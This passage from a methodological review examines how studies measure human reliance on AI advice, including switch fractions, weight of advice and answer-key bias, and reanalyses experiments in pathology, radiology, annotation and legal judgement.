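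Schoeffer and colleagues also measure the quality of reliance, or Q. It shows where final accuracy falls between its two limits, with 0 for the lower limit and 1 for the upper. Q measures the right thing, but comparing it between studies is harder than they suggest. They say the AI's accuracy does not affect Q, but that accuracy is part of the formula. When a + r is above 1, random acceptance gives an expected Q of 1 minus the smaller of a and r. This chance level is 0.33 for the experiment with static explanations, where the observed Q was 0.29. It is 0.43 for the fairness study without explanations, where the observed Q was 0.53. Different chance levels therefore account for much of the gap between the two studies, although only the participants in the fairness study did better than chance.

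In a small sample, a person can also beat the AI by luck. If an AI gets six of ten questions right and a person changes one of its proposals at random, there is a 40% chance that the person changes one of the four wrong ones and beats the AI. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that even with 100 questions, someone who keeps 95 of this AI's proposals at random has about a 31% chance of beating it.

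### Relying too much and relying on the wrong cases

The usual definition of over-reliance also leads to a contradiction when a person accepts proposals at random. Suppose a person keeps a random 90% of the proposals from an AI that is right 80% of the time. On average, 26 of 100 final answers are wrong, because the person accepts 18 wrong proposals and changes 8 right ones. Most of these errors count as over-reliance, but the person would make fewer errors by accepting more proposals.

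Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in earlier research and proposed resolving it by separating how often a person follows the AI from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They count only cases where the person's independent judgement differs from the AI's proposal, because following the AI makes no difference when the two agree. They define the reliance level as the share of these cases in which the person goes with the AI.

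They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information, knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, and always follows the one with the better chance. The appropriate level of reliance is how often this ideal decision-maker follows the AI. Following the AI more often than that is over-reliance, and following it less often is under-reliance. Someone can therefore accept a wrong proposal without over-relying, if the AI was more likely to be right at the time.

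In an invented example, a person judges whether each of 100 texts evokes anger, first alone and then with an AI's proposals. The person's first answers match the AI's on 60 texts, and 54 of those shared answers are right. They disagree on the other 40, so exactly one of them is right on each. The AI is right on 18 of the 20 plainly worded texts in this group and on 8 of the 20 ironic ones. Overall, the AI gets 80 texts right and the person alone gets 68.

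Guo and colleagues calculate four scores from data like these:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, here 80.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Following the AI on plain texts but not on ironic ones gives 54 + 18 + 12 = 84.
- The restricted benchmark is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI as often as the real person does.
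- The last is the real person's score.

The gap between the benchmark and the restricted benchmark is the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The gap between the restricted benchmark and the real score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, which is 4 points here. The table gives the expected results for four ways of handling the 40 disagreements.

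| When the person follows the AI | Agreement | Accuracy | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 plain texts, no ironic ones | 80% | 84% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 plain and 10 ironic, at random | 80% | 74% | 0 | 2.5 |
| All 20 plain, 10 ironic at random | 90% | 82% | 0.5 | 0 |
| All 40 | 100% | 80% | 1 | 0 |

Two of these people agree with the AI 80% of the time, which equals the AI's accuracy, and both have the appropriate reliance level, but their own accuracy differs by ten points. The person with 90% agreement over-relies on the AI but still does much better than the one who follows it on a random half of the disagreements.

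Guo and colleagues apply the method to three published experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people law school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirm that they did, but find that this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than information about which questions it tends to get wrong.

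In another experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to identify fake hotel reviews and measured trust by how often they accepted the AI's labels. The AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from their judgement. In every condition, people would have done better by always following the AI. Telling them the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of important words, but a similar reliance loss.

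In the third experiment, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a more appropriate level of reliance on it but slightly higher discrimination loss.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much the ideal decision-maker knows. When every case is unique, as with hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues' main calculation assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the outcomes in advance and so always picks whichever side was right. No real person could meet that benchmark, so some of the discrimination loss may be unavoidable. Their conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with a less demanding benchmark that groups similar cases.

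The framework also requires the person's independent judgement and lets the person choose only between their own answer and the AI's. Guo and colleagues leave partial corrections to future work.

### When agreement rises without accuracy

In experiments, changing how an AI presents its advice often raises agreement but does not always raise accuracy. In *More Isn't Always Better*, a 2026 experiment with advice from several AIs, agreement was highest in all three tasks when the AIs were unanimous, but accuracy in cases of initial disagreement was significantly higher in only two.

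Jakubik and colleagues had 121 people decide on 12 loan applications with an AI that was right on eight. Participants who also saw how much money the AI expected each decision to make or lose tended to follow the AI more often, especially when it was wrong. The researchers call these findings preliminary.

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) treat agreement, which they call alignment, as a sign of trust. They tested models that identify features a person would recognise, such as scaly skin, and then use them to make a diagnosis. Participants could correct these features with sliders and see the diagnosis update.

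Twelve doctors and trainees with dermatology expertise each diagnosed ten skin images. They agreed with the model 80.8% of the time, although it was right on only 70% of the images. Their diagnoses were right 78.3% of the time, about eight percentage points more often than the model's, even though they trusted it too much by the rule that agreement should match the model's accuracy.

The 80.8% includes agreement with diagnoses that changed after participants moved the sliders. Agreement with the model's first diagnosis was 77.5%. At that rate, the experts' accuracy could have been anywhere between 47.5% and 92.5%. Accepting the model's diagnoses at random at the same rate would have given an accuracy of about 61%. If only two diagnoses were possible, the totals imply that the experts kept about 90% of the model's correct diagnoses and about half of its wrong ones, so they could clearly tell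 many of the errors from correct answers. The study did not measure their accuracy without the model.

Furby and colleagues apply the matching rule to the sliders and conclude that the sliders helped experts calibrate their trust. Experts agreed with the first diagnosis 65.6% of the time on images where they used the sliders, which is close to the model's accuracy, and 81.8% of the time on the other images. The accuracy figures offer little support for that conclusion, since experts who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time and those who never did were right 78.0% of the time. Experts may also have used the sliders when they already doubted the diagnosis, which would lower agreement on those images even if the sliders had no effect.

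In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. One version of the model recommended the best move in 98.9% of test cases and the other in 81.3%. (The paper's discussion compares agreement with 99.8% and 96.4%, but those figures describe how well the models recognised the cards.) Showing participants what the model had recognised raised both agreement and accuracy. Results for the sliders were less consistent. The table covers the groups that had sliders. Some of these groups also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the image that influenced the model.

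| Model | Saliency maps | Agreement without / with slider use | Accuracy without / with slider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | no | 78.8% / 92.9% | 86.6% / 83.8% |
| Accurate | yes | 76.0% / 100% | 83.4% / 83.4% |
| Inaccurate | no | 74.8% / 76.2% | 75.7% / 84.3% |
| Inaccurate | yes | 78.5% / 89.5% | 83.5% / 86.6% |

Agreement was higher with slider use in all four groups, but accuracy was higher only with the inaccurate model. The largest gain in accuracy, 8.6 points, came with the smallest rise in agreement, 1.4 points. Only 23 people used the sliders, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

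The accuracy limits also reveal a problem with combining these figures. Participants who saw what the accurate model had recognised, but had no sliders, agreed with its advice on 84.5% of moves. If the model was right 98.9% of the time, their accuracy can't have been above 85.6%, yet Furby and colleagues report 91.0%. The figures probably aren't directly comparable. Accuracy is averaged across participants, while agreement appears to be averaged across moves, and the model may have made more mistakes in the games people played than in its test. Readers can use the limits to interpret a study's agreement score only if all three figures cover the same set of decisions.

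## Finding out what the person would have decided alone

Two people can end up equally close to an AI's proposal even if the proposal influenced only one of them. Suppose an AI estimates that 60% of the cells in a tissue image are tumour cells. A pathologist who first thought 40% sees the proposal and settles on 50%. Her colleague thought 50% from the start and stays there. Both final answers are 10 points from the proposal, so any measure of agreement gives them the same score, even though she moved halfway to the proposal and he didn't move.

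To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone. They can ask everyone for an answer before showing the proposal, or compare people who see proposals with people who don't.

### Measures for labels and diagnoses

The switch fraction measures how often people switch to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Relative AI reliance measures the same thing, but only for cases in which the person was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often people keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

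The table applies the three ratios to three invented reviewers. Each answers 100 yes/no questions with an AI that is right on 80 of them. No reviewer changes a first answer that matches the AI's.

| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| Disagreements where the AI was right | 20 | 20 | 6 |
| – of these, switched to the AI's answer | 16 | 12 | 0 |
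| Disagreements where the AI was wrong | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| – of these, switched to the AI's answer | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Agreement | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Switch fraction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Final answers that were right | 84 | 76 | 80 |

All three agreed with the AI equally often, but the AI had no effect on Cleo's answers. Ana and Ben also have the same switch fraction, yet Ana got eight more answers right than Ben because she mostly followed the AI when it was right. Ben followed it 60% of the time whether it was right or wrong. When someone follows right and wrong proposals at the same rate, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance add up to 1. A higher sum means that the person follows right proposals more often than wrong ones. Neither ratio means much alone, since Cleo's self-reliance is perfect only because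 she never changes her mind.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed reporting the two ratios as a pair. In their test, 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from an AI. The AI was wrong about half of the reviews. When the AI gave no explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. People therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they followed right advice, so they could barely tell the two apart. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

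When the AI highlighted the words behind its advice, people followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.6% of the time. This difference is a better sign that people could tell right advice from wrong, but the rise in relative AI reliance was borderline significant (p = 0.05), and final accuracy was only 56.3%.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI confirms the person's first answer, because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. Campagner and colleagues include some of these cases by asking for confidence before and after the advice. They count a rise in confidence as appropriate reliance if the clinician and the AI are both right, and a fall if both are wrong. Unlike the ratios, their measure captures the effect of a wrong AI reassuring a doctor, who may then stop looking for the error. But it mixes changes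 of answer with changes in confidence in one score.

### Weight of advice

For numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the share of the distance to the proposal that the person moves:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (proposal − first answer)

A weight of 0 means the person didn't move, and 1 means they adopted the proposal. The pathologist who moved from 40 to 50 has a weight of 10/20 = 0.5, and her colleague has a weight of 0. The weight is negative if someone moves away from the proposal and greater than 1 if they overshoot it.

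The formula divides by zero when the first answer equals the proposal, and it produces extreme values when the two are close. Someone who moves from 59 to 62 after seeing a proposal of 60 has a weight of 3. Researchers often replace values outside the range from 0 to 1 with the nearest limit, which hides such reactions.

A normalised version avoids these problems. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, use it to study how pathologists respond to an AI:

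normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − proposal| + |final − first|)

The two versions match when the final answer lies between the first answer and the proposal, and differ otherwise, as the last three rows show.

| First answer | Proposal | Final answer | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
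| 40 | 60 | 30 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60 | 60 | 65 | undefined | 0.5 |

A person who moves from 40 to 30, away from the AI, still gets a positive normalised weight. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the measure loses the direction of the change. But it needs only distances, so researchers could also use it for outlines, with one minus intersection over union as the distance.

### How far a person should move

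A weight of 0.5 can be too high or too low, depending on how accurate the person and the AI are. Let σ_H be the person's typical error and σ_A the AI's (both standard deviations). Suppose that neither tends to be too high or too low and that their errors are unrelated. If the person gives the proposal a weight of w, the expected squared error of the final answer is:

(1 − w)²σ_H² + w²σ_A²

Increasing w reduces the part of the error that comes from the person and increases the part that comes from the AI. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where (1 − w)σ_H² = wσ_A². Solving for w gives the best weight:

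w = σ_H² ÷ (σ_H² + σ_A²)

If the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight on the AI's proposal is 0.5. If the person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 5, the best weight is 100/125 = 0.8, and the typical error of the final answer falls to 4.5. Someone who moves only halfway toward the proposal has a typical error of 5.6 and would do better to accept it unchanged.

Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis for the view that a weight of 50% is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice. By the formula, this holds only when the adviser is about as accurate as the person. They also cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's cancer risk estimates a mean weight of about 0.54. We can't tell from these figures whether people relied on advice too much or too little unless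 we know how large the person's and the adviser's errors were.

People and AI systems can also make the same mistakes, for example if an image is badly stained. If ρ is the correlation between their errors, the expected squared error has an additional term, 2w(1 − w)ρσ_Hσ_A, and the best weight becomes:

w = (σ_H² − ρσ_Hσ_A) ÷ (σ_H² + σ_A² − 2ρσ_Hσ_A)

When the person and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is still 0.5, but shared errors make combining their estimates less helpful. If both have a typical error of 10, averaging reduces it to 7.1 when their errors are unrelated, but only to 8.7 when the correlation is 0.5. When one is more accurate, shared errors increase the best weight for its estimate. For example, if the person's typical error is 10, the AI's is 5 and the correlation is 0.5, the best weight for the AI is 1, so including the person's estimate doesn't improve accuracy.

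### The pathology experiment

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. More than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants first worked alone. After a two-week break, they saw the same images again with an AI's estimate, the cells it had detected, and examples to explain its reasoning. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

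The average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0 with the AI. The mean normalised weight was 0.51. The researchers also fitted a regression that predicted the final estimate from the expert's first estimate (coefficient 0.55) and the AI's (0.44). They conclude that the AI influenced the final estimates almost as much as the experts' own judgement did.

The figures don't establish this, because nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI. A pathologist who ignores the AI can easily give a slightly different number two weeks later, and the normalised weight counts that difference as reliance. Suppose the first estimate is 40 and the AI's is 60. A second estimate of 44 gives a normalised weight of 0.20, and a second estimate of 36 gives 0.14. The ordinary weights are 0.2 and −0.2, which cancel out over many images, but normalised weights don't cancel out because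 they can't be negative. The problem is worse when the AI's estimate is close to the first one. If the AI says 42 and the pathologist moves from 40 to 46, the normalised weight is 0.6.

Random variation could even produce the whole result. If the first estimate, the AI's estimate and the second estimate are equally error-prone and their errors are unrelated, the second estimate is on average as close to the AI's as to the first. The mean normalised weight is then exactly 0.5, even if the AI has no influence. A pathologist's two estimates probably resemble each other more than this, so the mean weight without any influence is likely to be lower than 0.5, but we can't tell from the experiment what it is.

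The regression has a similar weakness. The AI's estimate and the pathologist's second estimate both depend on how many tumour cells the image contains, so one helps predict the other even if the pathologist never looks at the AI's estimate. In the imagined case, both coefficients would approach 0.5 if the images varied widely.

The AI probably had some influence, since errors fell. But the round with the AI always came second, so seeing the images again may have helped too.

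Other findings from the experiment are ambiguous for the same reason. More experienced participants had lower normalised weights, which could mean that they relied less on the AI or that their own estimates were more consistent. The higher weights under time pressure could also reflect more erratic estimates. The AI's coefficient was 0.74 when the AI was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference suggests that the experts recognised good advice, but it could also arise because their first estimate was often poor when the AI was closer, and a second look alone would tend to move their estimate closer to the truth, and therefore to the AI's.

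The researchers also checked decisions at a clinical threshold. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to an unreliable test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert whose first estimate was on the opposite side of the threshold from the AI's switched to the AI's side. The switch was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38.

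The average error fell, but harmful switches can still outnumber helpful ones. An expert who moves from 80% to 70% when the truth is 65% reduces the error by 10 points without changing the decision. One who moves from 28% to 22% when the truth is 27% adds only four points of error but reverses a correct decision. Some harmful switches involved larger errors, though, since the final estimates after these switches were off by 23.6 points on average.

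Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful switches by all 560 estimates and report a 7% rate of automation bias. This rate depends on how often the AI was wrong when the expert had been right at first. Relative self-reliance would use only those cases, but they don't report how many there were. Some experts might also have changed a right estimate to a wrong one on a second look without any AI.

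### Medical studies that recorded a first diagnosis

The four studies that Campagner and colleagues analyse avoid the two-week gap. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice immediately afterwards and then gave a final diagnosis. Campagner and colleagues report a total of 330 clinicians, although the samples they list add up to 314.

*Calibrating Reliance*, a 2026 conference paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, reports on studies of the same four kinds, with the same numbers of clinicians. It counts six settings because it splits the endoscopy study into three parts. The table combines figures from both papers.

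| Study | Clinicians | AI accuracy | Final agreement | Switches to the AI, as a share of all decisions | Switch fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 80% | 81% | 7% | 26–30% |
| ECGs | 21 | 70% | 79% | 10% | 32% |
| Spinal X-rays | 7 | 78% | 72% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 80% | 71% | 3% | 13% |

Endoscopists had the highest agreement, 81%, but switched to the AI's answer in only 7% of decisions, so most of that agreement was present before they saw the advice. Agreement was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, but the switch fraction was more than three times as high for X-rays. That estimate is rough, because seven orthopaedists judging 12 images made only 84 decisions.

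The last two columns describe the same switches with different denominators. Campagner and colleagues call both the "switch fraction", so a reader has to check whether a study divides by all decisions or only by disagreements.

The two papers almost certainly use the same data, since their samples match and their figures are consistent. In the X-ray study, Campagner and colleagues report that clinicians changed 24% of their diagnoses, 19% towards the AI and therefore 5% away from it. Final agreement was 72%, so the clinicians must have disagreed with the AI on about 42% of the images at first. Dividing 19 by 42 gives 45%, very close to the 44% in the conference paper. The conference paper therefore reanalyses these studies and does not independently confirm their results.

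The papers still give different figures for how appropriate the reliance was. Both use the score that includes changes in confidence, but the overall figure is 0.51 in one paper and 0.28 in the other. On a scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, 0.51 would be "very good" and 0.28 is "poor". Different methods of averaging can't fully explain the gap, because scores for the same study can differ too. The MRI scores are close, at 0.28 and 0.27, but the ECG scores are 0.52 and 0.17. The switch counts are a safer basis for conclusions.

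Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring correct advice is a bigger problem than following wrong advice. Across the six settings, the odds of keeping a wrong first diagnosis were about twice the odds of switching to the AI's correct one. Clinicians usually kept a correct first diagnosis when the AI was wrong. But all of these clinicians had to record a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less willing to change it.

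### What asking first does to people

Asking people for a first answer can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. People may become committed to an answer once they have given it. Cabitza and colleagues list several names for this tendency, including cognitive inertia and belief perseverance. But someone who has worked through a case alone may also be better at spotting a wrong proposal. Neither effect occurs in ordinary correction work, where the proposal comes first. If commitment is strong, experiments that ask for an answer first will underestimate how much people rely on an AI when they correct its drafts.

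Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether it matters if people judge a case before or after seeing an AI's assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge how likely defendants were to be guilty, using witness statements that pointed clearly towards guilt or innocence. Half gave their own judgement first, then confirmed or changed an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. The other half confirmed or changed the AI's assessment first, then gave their own judgement with the assessment no longer on screen. The AI's assessment was right for the first two defendants and wrong for the third.

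On the third case, 66.2% of people who made their own judgement before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 36.8% of those who made it afterwards. Researchers therefore can't recover an independent judgement by asking people for their own view after showing them a proposal.

Judging the case first did little to protect participants from the wrong assessment. When they had to confirm or change that assessment, 43.2% of those who had already judged the case were right, compared with 34.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among those who had judged first, the number of right answers fell from 49 to 32 out of 74 after they saw the assessment. Many of them were therefore not strongly committed to their first answer.

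However, only 10 of the 74 ended up with the AI's answer. Participants could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt, and another 32 chose "medium". A switch fraction would miss these people because it counts only complete changes to the AI's answer.

In a second experiment, 260 people gave their own judgements of nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's assessment gave an average rating of 18.1, and those who judged after seeing it gave 28.2. When the statements pointed to guilt but the AI suggested innocence, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. If we treat the AI's "high" as 100 and its "low" as 0, the AI moved the average judgement 11% to 12% of the way towards its own assessment. Again, the order made no significant difference when the wrong assessments were on screen. Of those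 who judged first, 31.3% were right on all three cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 29.5% of the others.

Other experiments found larger effects of asking first. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, people looked for the main source of carbohydrates in a meal. Those who answered before seeing wrong AI advice followed it less often and performed better than those who saw it immediately. But in the image-labelling experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, asking first reduced both agreement and accuracy. Whether asking first helps or harms performance seems to depend on the task and on how good the AI is, so a reliance score from an experiment that asks first may not apply to correction work.

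In some workplaces, people can give their own answer before seeing the AI's as part of the normal process. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* compares AI help from the start with AI help as a check afterwards. Eight professionals marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. When the AI's help came afterwards, their independent scores were already on record. They counted arousals more accurately this way, but they worked faster with help from the start, and most preferred it.

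The study can't show that the order caused the difference, because each condition used a different patient's recording. The AI found 95% of the arousals in the recording that participants checked afterwards with explanations, but only 75% in the one where they had explanations from the start.

### Using a control group instead

Researchers can compare people who see the AI's proposals with a control group that doesn't, instead of asking each person for two answers. If they assign people or items at random, the difference in agreement between the groups measures the average influence of the proposals. In the skill-tagging study by Ren and colleagues, students who never saw the AI's tags matched them on single skills about half as often as students who did, so about half of the agreement would have occurred without the proposals.

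When people estimate numbers, a control group also gives an average weight of advice. If people without proposals estimate 40 on average, the AI proposes 60, and people who see the proposal estimate 50 on average, the average weight is 0.5. Each person estimates only once, so differences between a person's repeated estimates don't bias this figure. But the average can't distinguish everyone moving halfway from half of the people adopting the proposal while the others ignore it. A control group can't show which right answers a particular person gave up, so it can't give an individual's relative self-reliance.

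Control groups also need many answers. Suppose agreement is 60% without proposals and 80% with them, and each group gives 100 independent answers. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, or more if the same few people give all the answers. The groups must also be comparable. Wang and colleagues compared outlines from before and after their hospital introduced its AI, so any other change in the department's habits during that time would also affect the result.

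Studies that ask for two answers can use a control group to correct for random variation. In the pathology experiment, a second group could have made two estimates for each image without seeing the AI's estimates. The researchers could then have calculated this group's normalised weights as if it had seen them. Random variation alone would produce this group's score, so only the amount by which the first group scored higher would count as reliance.

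In everyday correction work, a team can withhold the AI's proposals on a random sample of items. At the pace of the Polish emotion project, withholding them on one text in ten would add about 5% to the total time and give the team a continuous record of how often its annotators agree with the model when they can't see its labels.

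## Whether the AI and the answer key are good references

A person's independent judgement shows how far an AI's proposal moved them, but not whether it moved them toward the correct answer. Researchers check this by comparing the answers with an answer key, a set of reference answers for the same items. The key can contain errors too, some of which make an AI and anyone who follows it look better than they are.

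Anyone who interprets closeness to an AI's proposals as a sign of quality makes three assumptions:

- The AI is accurate on the cases the person is correcting.
- The key does not contain the same errors as the AI.
- Nobody used the AI's proposals to make the key.

### Accuracy on the cases at hand

Developers measure an AI's accuracy on a test set, but the people who review its proposals may have harder cases. Suppose an AI gets 90% of yes/no questions right in testing but only 60% in the current batch. A reviewer who keeps 95% of its answers can then get at most 65% right, although the tested accuracy would imply at least 85%.

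*The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) found a drop of this size when the language model GPT-4o labelled American news as left, centre or right. GPT-4o matched the reference label for 62% of full articles from an older dataset, but for 42% of articles from a newer collection, where it saw only headlines and snippets of about 77 words. Snippets contain less evidence, but the articles and the labelling method also differed, so the shorter text may not explain the whole drop.

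The model's label also sometimes depended on whether the researchers asked for a brief or a detailed explanation. The two requests produced different labels for 8 of the 60 articles in a later experiment, so how often a reviewer agrees with the AI on such articles depends on which response they saw.

### Errors that the AI and the key share

Suppose an AI is wrong about 10 of 100 scans, and the answer key is also wrong about 10. The AI scores 100% if they are wrong about the same scans and 80% if their errors never overlap, although its true accuracy is 90% in both cases.

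A reviewer who judges every scan correctly scores 90% no matter which errors the AI makes. If the AI makes the same errors as the answer key, she scores lower than a colleague who accepts every proposal without looking at the scans, and her ten corrections count as under-reliance. This could easily happen if the developers trained the AI on labels from the same source as the key.

*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) examines this problem by scoring the same set of decisions against two answer keys. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students without medical training judged whether 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. Each student did this in two sessions 28 days apart, once alone and once with an AI, in random order. In the AI session, they gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis with its confidence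 and a heatmap, and then gave a final diagnosis.

The researchers had trained the AI on labels from a public repository, and they deliberately chose the 50 images so that it matched the repository's label on only 35. On the other 15, it missed the disease eight times and raised seven false alarms.

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis from 0 (none) to 4 (severe), and grade 1 is borderline. The repository's labels put 25 of the knees at grade 0, 25 at grade 2 or higher, and none at grade 1. Early results showed a pattern of disagreement among these labels, the students and the AI, so the researchers had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the images again. The three graders did not see the repository's labels, the AI's diagnoses or the students' answers, and they met to settle their disagreements.

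The panel rated 23 of the 50 knee images as grade 1. It judged 21 of the other 27 to be diseased and six healthy. These judgments reversed the repository's label on five images, all from healthy to diseased.

With the repository's labels as the key, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.002). With the panel's key, which leaves out the 23 borderline images, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the gain was not significant in the main model (p = 0.178). Only the scoring changed between the two calculations, not the students' diagnoses.

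Measured over-reliance, here the share of all decisions in which a student accepted a wrong proposal, fell from 15.6% to 7.8%. Leaving out the borderline images alone reduced it to 11.4%, more than half of the drop. The rest came from the five images with reversed labels. The AI had diagnosed osteoarthritis on three of them, so 101 acceptances that had counted as over-reliance became appropriate. It had not done so on the other two, where 51 acceptances changed from appropriate to over-reliance.

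The table shows five ways of scoring the same decisions. The odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer with and without the AI, so a ratio of 1 means the AI had no effect. The last two over-reliance rates come from the study's counts of 354 and 533 cases among 2,550 decisions.

| Key | Images | Odds ratio | p | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | all 50 | 1.23 | 0.002 | 15.6% |
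| Repository | 27 clear ones | 1.14 | 0.087 | 11.4% |
| Panel | 27 clear ones | 1.16 | 0.178 | 7.8% |
| Panel, borderline counted as healthy | all 50 | 1.02 | 0.841 | 13.9% |
| Panel, borderline counted as diseased | all 50 | 1.11 | 0.271 | 20.9% |

The kind of over-reliance also depends on how borderline knees are classified. If they count as healthy, most over-reliance (247 of 354 cases) consists of accepting the AI's false alarms. If they count as diseased, all of it consists of accepting the AI's missed diagnoses.

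These rates partly reflect how often the AI was wrong under each key. Students accepted about 52% of the proposals that were wrong by the repository's labels and 35% of those that were wrong by the panel's key for the clear images. A researcher could therefore report that the same students missed about half of the AI's errors or about a third, depending on the key.

The AI may still have helped. On the 27 clear images, the two keys give almost the same odds ratio, so the gain shrank mainly because the borderline images dropped out. Two other tests with the panel's key showed a small but significant benefit (p = 0.037 and 0.046). A student could also score 77.8% on the clear images by diagnosing osteoarthritis every time, since 21 of the 27 knees were diseased. If diseased and healthy knees count equally, accuracy rises from 76.4% to 81.0%, almost as large a gain as under the repository's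 labels. But half of that score depends on only six healthy knees, and the AI was right about all six.

They also don't show that the panel was right and the repository wrong. The panel members agreed poorly with each other before their meeting. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.181 for the five grades and 0.381 for a yes or no. The panel sometimes gave different final grades to images that had received identical individual ratings. It also gave higher grades on average than the repository, so it may simply have had a lower threshold for disease. Baltay and colleagues accept that they have two competing expert keys and that neither clearly corrects the other.

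The researchers also found no sign of the shared errors they had worried about. On the 28 images where the panel disagreed with the repository's label, the AI matched that label 61% of the time, compared with 82% on the other images. But they had chosen images to balance the AI's missed cases and false alarms, so the study can't show whether such models usually repeat the errors in their training labels.

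Measured against the repository's labels, seeing the AI's diagnosis raised students' accuracy by 7.7 points on the borderline images, where the panel could not say whether the knee was diseased, and by only 2.5 points on the clear ones. A model trained on labels from one source can learn how that source labels borderline cases. People who follow the model then score well on those cases without necessarily becoming better at diagnosis.

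Even the link between personality and accuracy depended on the key. More extraverted students were less accurate when scored against the repository's labels, but more accurate, though not significantly, when scored against the panel's key. With 51 students and six characteristics tested, the original link may well have been due to chance.

### Keys made with the AI's help

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment in which annotators adopted many of a language model's suggestions, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara also tested what happens when labels made this way become the key. They had preregistered the study, meaning that they recorded their plans before collecting data. (The preprint counts 410 annotators, but the published version counts 350.)

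In the main task, annotators marked which of 20 themes appeared in 200 quotes from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five annotators read each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some annotators worked alone, while others saw themes GPT-4 had suggested, either as a line of text or as highlighted options.

Annotators who worked alone chose 40% of the themes GPT-4 suggested, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%. This changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. Annotators who worked alone found "basing decisions on data" in 4 quotes, and those who saw the suggestions as text found it in 19. That moved it from the least common of three personal motives for vaccination to joint second.

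The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 labels against both keys. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model gave. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people had made alone and 0.79 against those they had made with its suggestions. For the theme "health education and support", its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

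The labels people made without GPT-4 were not necessarily better. Annotators showed only low to medium agreement on these themes in a preliminary test, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes they had missed. But the score of 0.79 isn't evidence of this, because annotators who tend to adopt suggestions will move the answer key towards GPT-4's labels whether those labels are good or bad. Specialists might adopt fewer suggestions than these annotators, who were crowdworkers with an ambiguous task.

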